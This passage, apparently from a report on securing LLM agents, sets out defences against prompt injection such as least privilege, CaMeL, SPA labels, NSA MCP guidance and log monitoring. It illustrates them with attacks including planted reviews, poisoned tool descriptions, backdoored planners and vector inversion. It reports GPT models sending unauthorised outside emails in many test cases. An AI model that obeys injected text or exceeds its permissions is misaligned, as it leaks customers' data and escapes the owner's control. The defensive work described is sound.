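Some of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own results also support explicit limits. In another test, a colleague's email combined an authorised request with a request to write to someone outside the company. GPT-5.4 sent the outside email in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user had stated that outside emails needed approval, the rates fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12% for GPT-5.2. Ordinary code that enforced the same limit would have stopped the remaining outside emails.

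### Permissions, outbound channels and sandboxes

Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the access its job requires. For example, a database session can be restricted to the logged-in customer's rows, and the restriction holds whether a review, a poisoned note or a backdoor produced the query. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites results for Progent, a tool that controls agents' privileges and can work without changes to the agent. On AgentDojo, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. In the test of Meta's detectors, the rate without a defence was 17.6%, so the two tests don't show which approach works better.

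An attacker who wants to steal data also needs a way to send it out. The developer can keep private data and outbound channels apart, for example by blocking the part of the assistant that reads customer records from sending anything to outside addresses. NSA guidance gives an example of the risk without this separation. Users of GitHub's MCP server often gave their tools access to all their code, private and public, so a malicious tool could copy private material into a public project.

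NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which the US National Security Agency published in May, recommends these measures, among others:

- Put tools into zones according to how sensitive their data is, so that a tool for public weather data can't reach health records.
- Send outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits only certain addresses and kinds of request.
- Check every tool parameter against a fixed format and range, and against the setting in which the tool will use it.
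- Run each tool in a sandbox with no access to files or networks that it doesn't need.
- Sign messages and give them an expiry time, so that an attacker can't alter them or send them again later.
- Keep a list of all MCP servers and their versions, and scan the network for ones that nobody approved.

Most of these measures are ordinary security practice, and companies can add many of them without waiting for MCP to change. The NSA doesn't measure how well they work. Its examples of "real-world" problems include both vulnerabilities and researchers' demonstrations, such as one in which a malicious server's tool descriptions led a client to reveal WhatsApp messages.

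### Human approval

A person asked to approve an action may know something the model can't check. Human approval works best for rare and serious actions, such as a large refund, because people who see dozens of requests a day stop reading them. The request should also show everything that matters, which Cursor's approval window did not.

The NSA adds that approval often doesn't cover later changes to a server, the same gap that rug pulls exploit.

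Who approves a query also matters. Asking the shop's customer to approve a query for other people's addresses achieves nothing if that customer is the attacker. An employee has to decide, and needs to see whose data the query would return.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, proposed a system called CaMeL that applies such limits to every step of an agent's work. It separates the planning from the reading:

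1. One model reads only the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program.
3. When the program needs information from an untrusted text, a second model reads that text and returns the information. This model can't call tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it.
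5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the developer's rules. If a call breaks a rule, the system can block it or ask the user.

Suppose a customer asks the shop to email her the return period for her lamp. The planning model writes a program that searches the policies, has the second model extract the period, and emails it to the address in her account. An attacker may have planted a review with instructions for the second model to send the email elsewhere. Because that model can only return a value, it can at most supply a wrong return period, and it can't change the program or the recipient.

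The records follow a simple pattern from an older field called information-flow control. If the program computes a value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

$$\text{sources}(z)=\text{sources}(x)\cup\text{sources}(y),\qquad \text{readers}(z)=\text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y)$$

A summary that combines a customer's order with an outside email counts as partly untrusted, and only people allowed to read both can receive it. A rule for the email tool could require that the recipient be allowed to read the message and that the address not come from an untrusted source.

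This gives much firmer protection than training because text can't persuade the interpreter. However, it prevents the agent from completing some legitimate tasks. For example, if a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, the planning model doesn't have enough information to write a program. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a similar objection to isolating outside text, since an agent that can't act on an emailed approval will ignore a genuine one.

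CaMeL also relies on its planning model. A backdoor could make that model write a harmful program in response to an innocent request, although CaMeL would still apply its rules at each tool call. The model also needs a list of available tools, so a poisoned tool description could reach it unless the developer controls that list.

### Keeping labels between requests

An agent with memory can read an attacker's text during one request and act on it during a later one. *SPA* (2026) applies a plan-first design like CaMeL's to this problem. The agent must write a complete program before any tool runs, so the system can examine in advance how each result will affect later calls, including whether a call happens at all. For example, a program might issue a refund only if the courier reports a parcel lost.

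*SPA* saves data with its secrecy and trustworthiness labels and doesn't show the content to the planning model again. In the shop, a note from a stranger's email would still carry the stranger's label weeks later. *SPA* includes AgentDojo-MQ, its own version of AgentDojo in which attacks can take effect in a later request. In *SPA*'s evaluation, strong enforcement also makes the agent less useful.

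Companies can combine such designs with measures that make the model harder to mislead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft marks untrusted text, runs detectors on it, and has developed an information-flow system called FIDES.

### The shop's assistant with these limits

The shop can benefit from CaMeL's ideas without adopting the whole system. The table is based on the assumption that the model may at any time write the worst output an attacker could want.

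| Component | Permission | Check | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | Read the logged-in customer's orders | The database filters the rows | A wrong answer about that customer's order |
| Document store | Search policies and manuals | Named employees approve new documents | A false answer if a bad document gets in |
| Email tool | Write to the address in the customer's account | Code compares the recipient and removes outside links | A misleading email to the customer |
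| Refund tool | Propose a refund | An employee approves it | A refund the employee should have refused |
| Long-term memory | Read and write one customer's notes | Each note keeps its source label, and the customer confirms it | A plausible false note |
| Courier's MCP server | Receive a parcel number | Pinned descriptions and a fixed format for results | A false delivery status |
| Chat window | Show text | The browser loads no outside images | A false or harmful answer |
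| Vector database | Search, but not export vectors | Encrypted files and backups | Theft by someone who takes over the database server |

In the right-hand column, a misled model can still deceive the customer it is talking to, but it can no longer email everyone's addresses to an attacker. Each row also rules out something useful. For example, the assistant can't send a gift receipt to a customer's friend unless the customer first adds the friend's address to her account.

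### Attacks that get past the limits

A false but harmless-looking answer breaks none of these rules. If a planted document leads the model to say that the lamp's warranty lasts ten years, the assistant has still only searched a permitted store and shown text to the right customer. CaMeL would allow this because the program ran as planned. Only better control over the documents or a comparison with other sources could prevent the false answer.

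An attacker with leaked vectors from an old backup can recover the text by running Vec2Text on another computer. This doesn't involve the assistant, so the shop's rules and labels have no effect.

Malicious code in a trusted tool can also stay within the limits. The postmark-mcp package copied emails through the same service that delivered them, so a proxy that allowed the email service would have let the copies through. The checks can also fail, as happened when a domain on Salesforce's approved list expired.

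### Monitoring the whole application

Because some attacks will get through, Zhang and colleagues argue that companies should monitor LLM applications after release, much as security teams watch ordinary computers for signs of a break-in. Their position paper covers 14 kinds of threat and matches each type of attack with traces it might leave in a log. Several of these traces relate to the attacks on the shop:

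| What the application logs | What could be a warning sign |
|---|---|
| The source, rank and hash of each retrieved passage | A passage that someone changed recently, or that often precedes a safety violation |
| The passages that different users' searches return | One document that keeps ranking highly for unrelated questions |
| The format of each tool result | A long text in a field that should hold only yes or no |
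| The distance between a request's embedding and those of ordinary requests | A request far from anything the application normally receives |

The signal in the second row would help detect planted passages that attract many questions, including black-hole vectors. None of these signals proves an attack, since a new product can suddenly make one manual popular, and a customer with an unusual problem will send an unusual request. Zhang and colleagues propose what to record but don't report detection or false-alarm rates for these signals. Their framework also doesn't cover attacks during training, although a log of tool calls could still reveal the second, hidden call that a backdoored agent makes.

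The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, storing a hash of the result where possible, and connecting these logs to the company's existing security systems. Because tool parameters can contain customers' names, addresses and questions, the log becomes another store of private data. The shop has to restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it.
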